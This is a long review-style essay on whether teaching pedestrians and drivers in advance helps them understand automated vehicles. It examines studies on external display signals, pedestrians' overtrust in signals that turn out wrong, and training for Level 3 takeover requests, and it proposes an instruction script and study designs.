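| Seconds from the stop | Human driver | No display | Unexplained display | Explained display |
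|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 73 | 61 | 62 | 56 |
| 0 | 129 | 124 | 121 | 106 |
| +0.6 | 151 | 140 | 144 | 129 |
| +1.0 | 140 | 131 | 133 | 129 |
| +1.4 | 113 | 108 | 106 | 118 |
| +1.6 | 101 | 99 | 96 | 108 |
| +1.8 | 92 | 94 | 85 | 97 |
| +2.4 | 85 | 88 | 72 | 72 |
| +3.0 | 73 | 78 | 72 | 70 |

From 1.4 to 1.8 seconds after the stop, people's speeds varied more in the scenario after the instruction than in any other. Liu and Hirayama report this but still regard the hypothesis as confirmed.

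The pattern may have more to do with when people sped up than with how consistent they were. Speeds vary most while some people are accelerating and others haven't started. After the instruction, people reached full speed later. At 0.6 seconds they averaged 257 pixels per second, compared with 290 before. If some of them had learned to wait for the words, the period of greatest variation would also come later, lowering the spread around the stop and raising it a second or so afterwards.

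The spread had also been falling before anyone received an explanation. At the moment of the stop, it went from 129 to 124 to 121 over the first three scenarios. It then fell to 106 after the instruction, and practice at the earlier rate would not account for all of that drop. But when measured 0.4 seconds before the stop, the spread fell by about 8, then 7, then 6, so the smallest drop followed the instruction.

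The researchers did not test any of these differences in spread for significance. Their standard deviations also appear to combine variation between people with variation across each person's five crossings, and the hypothesis is only about the second kind. To test it, they would need to calculate each person's spread and then compare scenarios.

### How much of the gain came from the instruction

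Participants had already crossed in front of the car 15 times, including five times with the display, when they received the instruction. Some of them had probably worked out what the words meant. The paper gives one result per scenario for each rating, but the researchers collected ratings after every crossing, and those could help to show whether practice or the instruction produced the gain. The ratings should climb gradually from the eleventh crossing to the twentieth if it was practice, and jump between the fifteenth and the sixteenth if it was the instruction.

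There is some reason to think that the instruction contributed. The words blinked only after the pedestrian had finished crossing, when they may well have been facing away from the car, so someone could cross many times without noticing the blinking or connecting it with the car's departure. The roadside demonstration showed the whole sequence to people who were standing still and watching. But it was also another encounter with the car. Everyone received the sheet, the demonstration and answers to their questions, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

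A more basic problem is that participants rated their own understanding, which doesn't show whether it was correct. Someone who has just told the researcher that the explanation of a display was clear is also likely to report that the car is now easier to understand.

The car also stopped every time. The researchers had told participants at the outset that it would stop before the line, so even the uninstructed crossings didn't test what people believe about an unfamiliar vehicle. It was reasonable to feel less danger in front of this car, but the experiment can't show whether instructed people would notice a car that had failed to detect them, because none of the five statements describes a failure and no crossing included one. The researchers name overtrust as a subject for future work.

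Finally, pre-instruction is meant to prepare people for their first encounter, but nobody in this experiment received it before theirs. The researchers also didn't test anyone again days or weeks later. People with some practice reported that the car was easier to predict immediately after an explanation, but it is unclear how much of that was due to the explanation.

### A comparison with people who had no instruction

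*Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding* (2026) comes closer to separating instruction from practice, because half of its 30 participants received no explanation. The participants stood beside a straight road in virtual reality as automated cars approached. Some cars had a strip of cyan light along the bottom of the windscreen. When one of these cars was giving way, a bright segment of the strip moved towards the pedestrian's side. Otherwise, the whole strip glowed faintly and the car drove past at 50 km/h.

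Fifteen participants first watched a video of about three minutes explaining the light. All participants then saw four kinds of encounter, with or without the light and with the vehicle stopping or not, eight times each in random order. They pressed a button when they felt safe to cross.

The light led people to press the button 0.48 seconds earlier if they had not seen the video and 1.35 seconds earlier if they had. When the light was present, people who had seen the video pressed 1.20 seconds earlier than those who had not (p = .015). When it was absent, the difference was 0.33 seconds and not significant. This is good evidence that the video taught people something about the light, because a group that was simply bolder would have pressed earlier with or without the light.

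Participants also pressed earlier with practice, by about 0.11 seconds per trial. That adds up to roughly 0.8 seconds between the first trial and the eighth, or two thirds of the video's effect. In Liu and Hirayama's experiment, the instructed crossings came after 15 others, so a practice effect of this size could account for much of their gain. However, some of the practice effect in virtual reality may have come from learning how the car braked, because every car that gave way slowed down in exactly the same way.

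The instructed group's advantage in ratings of safety and trust lasted about two trials, so the three-minute video did about as much as two encounters with the light. The light raised the instructed group's perceived safety by 1.14 points on a seven-point scale from the first trial. In the other group, it made a significant difference only from the third trial onwards, but by the eighth its effect was slightly larger than in the instructed group. Even a short advantage could be valuable on a road, where the first encounter is with a real car.

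The published coefficients also suggest that the video may have had a side effect of making people suspicious of any car without the light, although such cars stopped just as often in this study. On the first trial, people who had watched the video rated the car with the light 0.48 points safer than the uninstructed group did, but rated the car without it 0.74 points less safe. Their trust ratings were 0.17 points higher with the light and 0.95 points lower without it. The instructed group may instead have been warier to begin with, which is quite possible with 15 people in each group. If the effect is real, teaching people about one car's display could make them uneasy around all cars without one.

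The study's design also allowed the researchers to measure accuracy, because half the cars did not stop and pressing for one of those would have been a clear mistake. They report how quickly people pressed for cars that stopped, but not how often each group pressed for cars that didn't. Someone who had learned to press early for every car would therefore score well on their main measure.

### Other instruction, and who has been left out

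Other experiments have used instruction to prepare participants without testing its effect. For *From Passersby to Placemaking* (2026), researchers at the University of Sydney sent every participant a slide about a flashing light band and required them to remember it before the session. Without an uninstructed group, the study could not measure what the slide taught. Participants were also told that the band means the vehicle "will stop and give way to you", which is a promise about the vehicle's behaviour as well as a description of its signal. In *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a virtual-reality study of 32 people, prior knowledge slightly influenced how participants perceived the signals. The researchers call for better user education, but their study tested displays and did not test teaching.

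Another approach is to teach pedestrians during the encounter. Nishiura, Yamada and Kurazume designed a head-mounted display for this purpose. They point out that many studies of external displays have not looked closely at whether the displays help pedestrians learn how an automated vehicle behaves. Pedestrians would have to wear the device, so for now it is better suited to a training session than to a street.

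Japan's government research programme on automated driving has studied public education as a separate topic. In *Research of Education Methods for Advanced Automated Driving Systems*, Itoh, Zhou and colleagues (2022) describe work on what drivers and pedestrians should know. But they tested their prototype materials in a driving simulator, which can't show whether the materials help pedestrians.

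In the same programme, Arame, Handa and colleagues, in *Verification of Affordance Effect of HMI in the VR Environment* (2021), analysed crossings by 101 people, including 28 aged 12 to 15 and 16 aged 65 and over. The older people were, the longer they took to start crossing, whichever message the car displayed. The study was meant to support pedestrian safety education, but participants received no detailed teaching about automated vehicles beforehand. Arame and colleagues report that a traffic safety course for the general public has only about five minutes of teaching time, and they note earlier findings that people may learn different amounts from a pamphlet, a quiz and a video with the same content.

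Children need particular attention because a signal can lead them to step into the road early. *Deciding when to cross in front of an autonomous vehicle* (Devi Subramanian, O'Neal and colleagues, 2024) compared adults with children aged 8 to 12. When the vehicle braked gradually and its signal came on early, both groups stepped out well before it had stopped. Instruction has to address this habit, but the researchers did not teach either group, so the study can't show whether instruction would make them wait.

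None of these experiments taught cyclists, who approach faster than pedestrians and have less time to read a display. Liu and Hirayama warn that their results may not apply to children or people over 70.

### A fuller script

A better script for the car park would keep the five statements and add the car's limits, the meaning of a dark display and the pedestrian's duties. The version below takes under two minutes to read aloud, which leaves time for a demonstration and questions in a five-minute lesson. The manufacturer would have to supply the detection distance and confirm every statement about the car.

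1. This car has no driver. Its sensors can detect people up to a certain distance (give the figure), but they may miss someone who steps out from between parked cars.
2. When the car detects a person in its path, it slows down and stops. The words "not moving" light up only after it has stopped. Wait for both before you step out.
3. The words mean that the car has stopped for somebody. It has not broken down and does not need help. If other people are nearby, it may have stopped for one of them and not for you.
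4. The words tell you nothing about other traffic. Look both ways, because another car may not stop.
5. The car normally waits until you have crossed. Then the words blink twice, the display goes dark and the car leaves. If the words blink while you are still in front of the car, get out of its way.
6. If the display is dark, do not assume that the car has detected you, even if it is standing still. It may be about to leave, or the display may be faulty.
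7. Other driverless cars may have different signals or none. A car without this display may still stop for you, so watch how it moves.
8. You decide whether and when to cross.

The seventh statement is included because instructed people gave lower ratings to cars without a light. The third directly corrects the breakdown theory, which Liu and Hirayama's sheet did not do.

Afterwards, the instructor should ask questions that have right answers, such as "The car is standing still and its display is dark. Why might that be?" or "The words are lit, but a van is blocking your view of the next lane. What should you do?" The instructor should record the first answers, explain any mistakes, and then ask again. For young children, the script could be cut to waiting for the wheels to stop, waiting for the words, and looking both ways, with practice at a pretend crossing.

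A script with more warnings may make people hesitate more and trust the car less than Liu and Hirayama's sheet did. The added hesitation would be a fault in front of a car that had clearly stopped for them, but not in front of one with a dark display.

### A design that separates instruction from practice

Researchers could measure the script's effect by randomly assigning people to three groups balanced for age. The groups would make the same crossings and differ only in when, or whether, they heard the script.

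| Group | First briefing | First block | Second briefing | Second block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early instruction | Script | 9 crossings | Neutral talk | 9 crossings |
| Late instruction | Neutral talk | 9 crossings | Script | 9 crossings |
| No instruction | Neutral talk | 9 crossings | Neutral talk | 9 crossings |

The neutral talk should last as long as the script and cover something unrelated to the signals, such as how engineers built the car. It should also include the same roadside demonstration, without commentary. Otherwise the instructed groups would see the car more often than the others, and the experiment would again be unable to separate the effect of explanation from the effect of exposure.

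Comparing the early group with the other two in the first block shows whether the script helps people who have never crossed in front of the car. Comparing the late group with the uninstructed group shows whether it still helps after practice:

effect of instruction = (late group's change between blocks) − (uninstructed group's change between blocks)

Suppose that correct predictions rise from 50% to 80% in the late group and from 50% to 70% in the uninstructed group. The script then accounts for 10 percentage points of the late group's rise and practice for the other 20. Liu and Hirayama's design has no uninstructed group, so all 30 points would have been attributed to the script.

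The crossings should take place in virtual reality, because some of the cars must fail to stop. Each block could mix cars that stop with their display lit, cars that stop with it dark, and cars that drive through, in random order and with varied braking. The researchers would pause some crossings to ask participants what the car will do next, why they think so, and how sure they are. They would also count how often people step out in front of a car that isn't stopping, and calculate how much each person's walking speed varies.

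Nine crossings per block would match the standard proposed in *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026), which scores a display by the percentage of pedestrians who understand all its signals after nine encounters. The score counts older people, minors and cyclists as well as other adults. If researchers plot that percentage after every crossing, they can measure how many fewer encounters pedestrians need to reach the same level of understanding with the script.

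After the second block, every participant should face one surprise trial. SIP-adus' *HMI and User Education* (2022) describes a suitable example from a virtual-reality study of 100 people, which compared displays rather than instruction. After ten ordinary trials, the eleventh added a large truck stopped just past the crosswalk and an oncoming car with a human driver. The automated car gave way as usual, so a pedestrian who relied on its message alone could walk into the path of the other car. In the new experiment, this trial would test whether the warning about other traffic had changed what people did. It can be used only once per person, because participants would expect it after that.

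The groups would need to be much larger than in the existing studies. Each group needs about 15.7/d² people to give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5% significance level. If the script improved understanding by 0.44 standard deviations, as in the car park, each group would need about 81 people, or 243 across three groups. With 15 people per group, as in the virtual-reality study of the light strip, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation. Testing whether the script works for children or for people over 65 would require a separate sample of 243 for each age group.

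## What pedestrians learn from repeated encounters, and when they trust the signal too much

Most pedestrians will probably see their first eHMI without having been taught what it means. If they could learn this by watching a few cars stop, they wouldn't need instruction. Several experiments have measured how much pedestrians learn this way. Others have examined what people do when a car shows a signal they have come to trust and then drives on.

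### Learning a signal by meeting it

In *Learning to interpret novel eHMI*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2022) had 40 people at the University of Leeds cross a simulated road between two approaching cars. In a quarter of the trials, the second car braked and showed a signal. For half the participants, the signal was flashing headlights, which British drivers often use to give way, although this is not an approved use under the Highway Code. The other half saw a new signal, a cyan light band that pulsed slowly around the windscreen. The researchers did not explain either signal. Each person completed 144 trials in three blocks and saw the signal 12 times per block.

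The measure was how much sooner people started to cross when a braking car showed its signal than when it braked without a signal. The table averages the published times across all car speeds and all gaps between cars.

| Block | Flashing headlights | New light band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 s sooner | 0.04 s sooner |
| 2 | 0.89 s sooner | 0.26 s sooner |
| 3 | 0.95 s sooner | 0.27 s sooner |

People acted on the headlights from the start. The light band made almost no difference in the first 12 encounters and about a quarter of a second's difference after that, so Lee and colleagues conclude that people needed a block of trials to learn it. The evidence for this is weak, because they report no test of whether the band's effect grew between blocks, and the effect was significant in only one of the 12 combinations of speed and gap. People also noticed the headlights at 31 m, compared with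 28 m for the band, but the car covered the extra 3 m in about 0.3 seconds, so visibility can't explain most of the difference between the signals.

Some new signals are quicker to learn, such as the directional light strip, which made uninstructed people feel safer from the third trial onwards.

In some studies, the learning that researchers report is closer to obeying the signal. Hochman, Parmet and Oron-Gilad (2020), in *Pedestrians' Understanding of a Fully Autonomous Vehicle's Intent to Stop*, showed 20 students 108 still images of a driverless car in one half-hour visit. In 96 of the images, the car had a red or green sign on its roof with a message such as "Cross" or "Driving", in words or as a symbol. The students pressed a key to say whether it was safe to cross. Their answers matched the sign 75% of the time, and did so more often as they saw more images.

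The researchers counted every mismatch as an error. But 18 of the 20 images with the most errors showed a car 9 m away with a green sign. Nobody can tell from a still image whether such a car is stopping, so refusing to cross was sensible. The images also didn't show what the car did next, so the students could not find out whether the sign was right. Some may have worked out what the symbols meant, but they had no evidence that the signs deserved more trust by the end.

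Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth (2022), in *Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting With Automated Vehicles*, invited 21 people, aged 21 to 26, to a test site three times within five days. In each session, an ordinary car approached four times, and then a car with a hidden driver and a light band on its roof approached 20 times. In half of the approaches, the car stopped. Participants held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross.

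When the "automated" car stopped for them, people felt safe for 80% of its approach in the first session, 83% in the second and 86% in the third. This rise was not significant (p = .087), with usable data from 17 people. With the ordinary car, which had no eHMI, the figure rose significantly, from 70% to 84%. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from getting used to the task and to seeing cars stop. Every session began with training on the eHMI, so the study can't show what people learn unaided or remember from one session to the next.

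In *Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Time Pressure, and Repeated Exposure on Crossing Decisions*, Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio (2022) likewise found that repeated encounters raised trust and shortened crossing times among 18 people in virtual reality. That is good for traffic flow if the car always does what its signal indicates.

### Whom the signal is for

Pedestrians can learn a signal's usual meaning without instruction because they see what the car does next. For example, the light pulses and the car stops a few seconds later. Learning whom the signal is for is much harder, because a car braking for a queue or another pedestrian at first looks much like one braking for you.

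Lee, Sidorov and colleagues tested this in virtual reality with 30 people (*Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, 2024). Each person faced 30 cars with no signal, 30 with the light band and 30 with flashing headlights, again without any explanation. In each set, 24 cars stopped for the pedestrian. The other six braked more gently and drove past to join a queue at a red light, showing the same signal as the cars that stopped.

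People could partly tell from the braking whether a car was stopping for them or heading for the queue. Most of those who crossed did so while the car was still far away or after it had almost stopped. When it was between 6 and 39 m away, they crossed in front of stopping cars about twice as often as in front of cars heading for the queue. Compared with no signal, flashing headlights raised the share of trials in which people crossed at these distances from 21% to 34% for stopping cars and from 11% to 17% for cars heading for the queue.

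The cars heading for the queue hit pedestrians 14 times. Eleven of these collisions happened with flashing headlights, in 174 trials (about 6%), two with no signal and one with the light band. Only five people had collisions, so the numbers depend heavily on a few participants, but the headlights' effect was significant.

Participants became more careful with experience. Nine of the 11 headlight collisions happened in the first or second misleading trial of a set, and participants gradually waited longer before crossing in front of cars that flashed and stopped. So experience can teach people that a signal may not be for them. But the signal in this experiment was misleading in one encounter out of five, and some participants learned this through a collision. On real streets, where mistakes involve real cars, people will learn more slowly if misleading signals are rarer.

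### When the signal is wrong

A signal can also be wrong. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) told 18 people that a green figure on the front of a car meant it would stop and a yellow hand meant it would not. Each person then had 12 trials in virtual reality, with a banknote in the road to tempt them out. For half the participants, the display was wrong once, in the ninth trial. Their trust, very high from the start, fell sharply after the error but recovered quickly.

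There were no collisions, but only four or five people saw the dangerous error, in which a car displayed a green figure but didn't stop. The others in that group saw a yellow hand on a car that did stop, an error that could only make them wait unnecessarily.

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues tested the dangerous error on a larger group in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020). They told 60 people that a pulsing light band meant the car was giving way, and gave each 50 trials in the Leeds simulator. The light came on in 18 of the first 36 trials, and the car gave way each time. In trial 37, the light came on when the car was 38 m away, but it continued at 48 km/h and arrived less than three seconds later.

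When the car passed, 35% of the participants were on the road. They had started walking as soon as the light came on and realised too late that the car wasn't slowing. The researchers excluded seven people from this figure because they had often walked out in front of cars that were not giving way. If the people in Holländer and colleagues' experiment had been just as likely to step out, there would still have been a 12% to 18% chance that all four or five stayed off the road, so the lack of collisions there is little reassurance.

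Eighteen correct signals can't rule out a fairly high failure rate. A signal that misleads people one time in ten has a 15% chance of being right 18 times in a row (0.9 to the power of 18). A pedestrian who has never seen a failure also doesn't know what one looks like.

In the failure trials, average trust dropped to around 2 out of 10 but recovered straight afterwards. In at least one group, participants' behaviour changed more than their ratings did. The light normally came on one second before the car braked for about half the participants (the early group) and one second after for the rest (the late group). When the light failed again in trial 50, some people in the late group were on the road as the car passed, but nobody in the early group was (p = .019). Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected the early light to cause more mistakes. They suggest that the early group had learned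 from the first failure to wait and check that the car was slowing.

Older people may respond differently, but the evidence is limited. All the participants in the three Leeds experiments were 36 or younger. Hensch and colleagues showed both working and malfunctioning signals to 19 younger and 17 older people. The older group rated the signals more positively, according to the editorial by Wintersberger, Dey and Löcken for *Interaction between automated vehicles and other road users* (2024). These ratings don't show whether older people would follow a faulty signal into the road, but they are a reason to repeat the failure trial with older people, who generally need longer to cross and have less time to correct a mistake.

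### What a lesson has to add

Teaching people only that "this light means the car is giving way" could make these mistakes more likely. People who don't know what a new signal means have to judge the car by its movement. Once taught, they have a reason to act on the signal before they have seen it fail. Liu and Hirayama's participants felt less danger after instruction, which is an improvement only if the car stops.

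The Leeds experiments fit this explanation. There was one collision in 174 misleading trials with an unexplained light band, whereas 35% of people stepped out in front of a car with an explained one. Lee and colleagues similarly conclude that explaining a new signal in advance affects pedestrians much as a familiar signal does. But the comparison between the experiments is rough, because the explained band was large and deliberately bright, and its car did not brake at all. The first figure also counts collisions while the second counts people who stepped out, and a person can step out without being hit. And since Kaleefathullah and colleagues explained the light to everyone, their experiment did not measure how many people would have stepped out without the explanation.

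The fuller script for the car park already tells people to wait until the car has stopped, and warns them that the signal may be meant for somebody else. A safer lesson would add that a lit signal can be wrong. None of the experiments described here compared people who received these warnings with people who did not, so it is unclear how much the warnings would help:

- **Watch the car.** Kaleefathullah and colleagues' instructions did tell everyone to cross or not "depending on the yielding behavior of the vehicle". About a third still walked out at the first failure, so a single sentence beforehand is probably too weak.
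- **The signal may be wrong.** The experiments let people experience a failure but did not test a warning about one. The experience seems to have helped the group with the early light.
- **It may be for someone else.** Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching this but did not test it. Lee and colleagues' participants became more cautious through experience alone.

Practice may therefore work better than a warning. A virtual reality lesson could include a few cars that signal that they will yield but then drive on, so that people make their first mistake where it can't hurt them. The caution people learn this way might not last, since trust recovered quickly in both failure experiments. After too many failures, people might also start to ignore the signal completely, a response to malfunctions that Holländer and colleagues report.

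To test such a lesson, researchers could teach one group only the signal's meaning and another group its limits as well, then give everyone one unexpected failure. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that step out, the number of people needed per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the fuller lesson halved the rate from 35% to 17.5%, the study would need about 95 people in each group to detect the difference. The researchers should also measure how long people wait in front of cars that signal correctly and stop, because a lesson that only frightened people could otherwise appear successful.

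### Whether a signal should need a lesson

One alternative is to signal through the car's movement, such as by braking early and firmly, which pedestrians already know how to read. Madigan, Mun Lee and Lyu (2023), in *Pedestrian interactions with automated vehicles*, tested 38 people at a simulated crossroads. Whether the car was yielding influenced them most, followed by whether there was a zebra crossing. In Joisten and colleagues' field study, by the third session people felt about as safe in front of the ordinary car as in front of the one with an eHMI.

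People are poor at noticing small changes in speed from a distance, and braking doesn't show whom a car is braking for. In *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence* (Tian, Luo and Tan, 2025), 23 people watched videos of a car stopping in three ways, with and without a sign reading "please cross" in Chinese. The sign made people more willing to cross and less anxious. It helped most when the braking was ambiguous, such as when the car slowed early but then kept a fairly high speed.

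The sign in that study is an example of a second alternative, which is to use a signal so clear that nobody has to learn it. Tian and colleagues argue that text has this advantage, though their participants found it hard to read on a moving car. Text also excludes young children and visitors who can't read the language.

A more serious objection is that a self-explanatory signal removes only the need to teach its meaning. People still need to learn its limits, and this becomes more important the easier the signal is to understand. People in Leeds understood flashing headlights without explanation, yet those signals were involved in most of the collisions. People can't tell from the words "please cross" which of them should cross, or whether the next lane is clear. At Madigan and colleagues' crossroads, the light signal had the most influence where there was no zebra crossing, and it led more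 people to cross while the car was still moving. Crossing early saves time but is dangerous if the car doesn't stop.

In *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026), 40 people took the roles of pedestrian, cyclist and driver of an ordinary car in virtual reality. The automated car had a light band on all four sides that pulsed when the car was giving way. In all three roles, the light made people feel safer, trust the car more and find the situation less mentally demanding. This is a good argument for using one signal for everyone, which would also mean teaching only one meaning.

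The experiment covered only encounters in which the automated car gave way to the participant, so it can't show what happens when the signal is wrong or meant for someone else. A light visible from every side makes the second problem more likely, because a cyclist and a pedestrian at the same junction may each think the car is giving way to them. Relying on a correct signal alone can also be dangerous. In one scene, the automated car gave way to a driver turning left while cyclists with right of way rode across the driver's path. A driver who understood the light but didn't look for other traffic could have hit one of them.

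## Teaching drivers before first use

Drivers can get a longer lesson than pedestrians because whoever sells or hands over the car can explain it first. Most experiments on what to teach drivers and how to teach it concern Level 3 automation, where a driver who has been reading or watching a film must respond within seconds to a request to intervene.

### How much to say about limits

A full list of a car's limits is long, so Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki (2021), in *How Does Explanation-Based Knowledge Influence Driver Take-Over in Conditional Driving Automation?*, tested how much drivers need to know. In a simulator, 100 people with no experience of automated driving received one of five explanations:

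1. nothing
2. that the system may reach a limit
3. what a request to intervene is
4. some typical scenes in which the system reaches a limit
5. all of the above

Hearing about typical scenes raised the share of drivers who took control successfully from 55% to 95%, or from 11 to 19 out of 20 drivers if the groups were equal in size. Explaining the request itself cut drivers' response time to the first request from 5.48 to 3.62 seconds, a difference of 41 m of road at 80 km/h. These advantages shrank as drivers experienced more requests, but they did not disappear. Some shrinking is expected, because drivers who had no explanation also learn from each request.

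Zhou and colleagues conclude that teaching drivers a few typical scenes prepares them better than explaining every possible situation. This comparison is partly conjecture, because none of their five explanations covered every situation. They also report that typical scenes helped drivers in situations the lesson had left out, which matters more because no lesson can cover everything.

Similar explanations also helped in a real car. *Effects of explanation-based knowledge regarding system functions and driver's roles* (Zhou, Kamijo and colleagues, 2021) reports a test-track experiment with 32 younger drivers (average age 37) and 24 older ones (average age 71). Half of each age group learned only that they might occasionally have to take control. The other half also learned what the alert looked and sounded like, and heard examples of situations that would trigger it. Everyone did another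 task while the car drove itself. Across ten requests to take control for the younger drivers and nine for the older ones, more of the drivers given the fuller explanation took control successfully. The experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the alert from that of knowing the examples, but it shows that a short explanation can help people in their seventies.

An overall test score can hide how little drivers have learned about limits. Manser, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*, showed 48 drivers a video about a simulated car with a Level 3 and a Level 4 mode. Their average score on 11 questions rose from 43.5% to 60.7%. On the three questions about operating the system, it rose by 34 percentage points. The other eight covered what the car or the driver should do in a given situation. If all 11 questions counted equally,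 the score on those eight rose by only about 11 percentage points. All the drivers saw the same video, so part of the gain may come from practice with the test.

The drivers then drove the car twice in each mode. In Level 3 mode, the car wandered in its lane where dirt covered the markings, and it followed motorcycles too closely. For half the drivers, a symbol flashed yellow whenever the system reached such a limit, but this made no difference to their scores. After the second Level 3 drive, drivers averaged 58.0%, slightly less than after the video. After the second Level 4 drive, in which the car handled the same scenes without trouble, they averaged 73.8%, perhaps simply because a car that handles every scene is easier to predict.

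### Teaching limits or teaching responsibility

A lesson can focus on where the system fails or on what the driver must do. DeGuzman and Donmez (2024) compared these approaches, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*. Drivers taught about their responsibilities took over sooner than those taught about the system's limits. Teaching limits also made people less interested in using driver assistance, particularly if they were new to it.

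One likely reason responsibility training works at Level 2 is that a driver who watches the road constantly can catch a failure that no list of limits mentions. Knowing the limits also seems to help. In Gaspar and colleagues' simulator, drivers who had learned the limits of cruise control responded sooner to obstacles it ignored than drivers who had learned only the controls. Teaching responsibility therefore seems better than teaching only limits, which in turn seems better than teaching only the controls. Neither comparison shows whether adding a few limits would improve a lesson on responsibility.

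Wang and colleagues combined the two for Level 3. They assigned 48 new drivers in China, average age 22, to three equal groups:

- The first group learned only the basics of using the system.
- The second also discussed real crashes, studied the limits of Level 3 and the effects of distraction, and learned about drivers' legal liability.
- The third had all of this and then practised taking over four times, with feedback on speed and accuracy after each attempt.

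The drivers then faced four requests to take over in a simulator, for roadworks or dense fog, while doing arithmetic or a memory task on a screen. They had 6 or 10 seconds to respond. The second and third groups switched the automation off 0.85 and 0.82 seconds sooner than the first group. Practice didn't make the third group faster than the second, but it did make taking over less demanding. On a 20-point workload scale, the third group's ratings were 2.4 points lower than the first group's and 1.6 points lower than the second's. The third group also stayed 11 cm closer to the centre of the lane than the first.

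Wang and colleagues suggest that teaching responsibility made drivers respond faster. But the faster groups had also learned about limits and the reasons for requests, which could also explain the difference. They had also been watching the road more before the request came. The second group spent 14.6 percentage points less of its time looking at the task screen than the first group did, and the third spent 22.8 points less. Some of these drivers probably responded sooner because they were already looking at the road.

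That would be a success at Level 2, but at Level 3 it suggests that drivers may have learned the wrong duty. A Level 3 system watches the road so that the driver can do something else, yet the training warned drivers about failing in their "supervisory duties". Drivers who keep watching are safer if the car fails to ask them to take over, but they lose much of the benefit of Level 3. Wang and colleagues didn't test what drivers believed their duties were. A lesson should state the driver's duty for the specific system it covers.

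### When a long list helps

Drivers need to know more of a system's limits when they must recognise them without help, as they must throughout a Level 2 drive and when deciding whether to switch on a more capable system. Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023), in *What does an Automated Vehicle class as a hazard?*, taught 96 British drivers to decide when to switch on the automation in an imaginary Level 4 car. The automation had many limits. For example, it worked on motorways and dual carriageways at 50 to 70 mph, but not in heavy rain, on sharp bends or where lane markings had faded.

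The researchers paired drivers by age, gender where possible, and how much control they felt they had over events on the road. One driver in each pair had 45 minutes to read a nine-page manual. The other read the manual and then took an online course that used text and 20 video clips to cover the automation's limits described in the manual. After each clip, drivers said whether it was safe to switch the automation on and why, and then read the correct answer. Everyone took a test of 20 other clips before and after training. The manual group's average score rose from 11.1 to 13.9, and the course group's from 9.8 to 17.8.

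The test exaggerates what the course group learned. Only three of the 20 clips showed safe conditions, so someone who answered "no" every time would have scored 17. The course had the same proportion of safe clips and could have taught drivers to answer this way. The average of 17.8 shows that at least some drivers recognised safe clips, but separate scores for safe and unsafe clips would have been much more informative.

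The reasons drivers gave are better evidence of learning. Before training, 46 of the 48 drivers in each group thought it was safe to switch the automation on where lane markings were poor. Some explained that the road was clear and the weather good, which are sensible reasons for a human driver. Afterwards, 39 people in the course group and 24 in the manual group cited the poor markings as a reason not to switch it on. Both groups had read about lane markings, but more people used the information in the course group, which had also seen examples and received feedback.

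A long list is therefore useful when a driver has time to compare the road with it and has seen what the items look like. It is much less useful in the seconds after a Level 3 request, because the car has already detected the limit and the driver needs to act. A long list can also discourage people. Trust fell in both of Merriman and colleagues' groups, although lower trust is good if people had expected too much of the car. A sensible compromise is to teach a few typical scenes first and keep the full list for reference.

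### Reading, watching and practising

Guo, Ebnali and Chen (2023), in *Is text-based user manual enough?*, gave 30 people with little or no experience of driving automation a written, video or interactive guide to a Level 3 system. The video showed the system in use, and the interactive guide let people practise. The three groups did not differ significantly in their knowledge of facts. The video group knew more than the written group about how to do things and about what to do in different situations. The interactive group knew more than the written group only about what to do in different situations.

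In the simulator, all three groups looked up about equally fast after an unexpected request to take control, but the interactive group took control soonest and controlled the car better. These drivers also watched the road more when the automation was less reliable. People who had read the written guide felt less safe after training than before. With about ten people per group, the study would have missed most differences smaller than 1.25 standard deviations, so the guides may have differed in how well they taught facts. The study also had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the written guide helped.

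A larger experiment did include an untrained group. Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020), in *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, divided 84 volunteers, average age 24, into four equal groups. The three trained groups spent about an hour on the same material. One watched it on a monitor, and the other two explored it in virtual reality, where one practised takeovers with a gamepad and the other with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone then took a 15-question test and drove a simulator while watching a nature documentary. The critical takeover request came when a stopped car blocked the lane, and drivers had ten seconds to respond.

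| Training | Knowledge test | Time to take over at the first critical request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 4.63 s |
| Video | 46.1% | 3.72 s |
| Virtual reality with gamepad | 63.0% | 2.94 s |
| Virtual reality with wheel and pedals | 65.8% | 2.83 s |

The differences in takeover time had disappeared by the second request. Ebnali and colleagues conclude that untrained drivers learn about automation by experiencing it. The drivers' response times support this, but all three critical requests involved the same blocked lane, and the researchers did not repeat the knowledge test after the drive. The untrained drivers may have learned only how to respond to a blocked lane. The first request also matters most for training, because an untrained driver who responds poorly to it on a real road may crash.

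After the first takeover, people who had trained with the wheel and pedals kept the car steadier in its lane than those who had trained with the gamepad, but this advantage disappeared after the second critical request. The wheel-and-pedals group was more likely to report moderate or severe dizziness (38% compared with 23%) and disorientation (43% compared with 19%). Their knowledge scores and takeover times were no better than those of the gamepad group, so a dealer with limited space would lose little by using a gamepad.

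Ebnali Harari, Hulme and colleagues (2019), in *How does training effect users' attitudes and skills*, tested 54 people before and after simulator training, video training or no training (18 per group). Both kinds of training made drivers faster and steadier when they took over, but the simulator group was better at deciding whether a takeover was necessary. Neither kind meaningfully reduced crashes, though crashes were presumably rare, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a real reduction.

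### Questions, feedback and games

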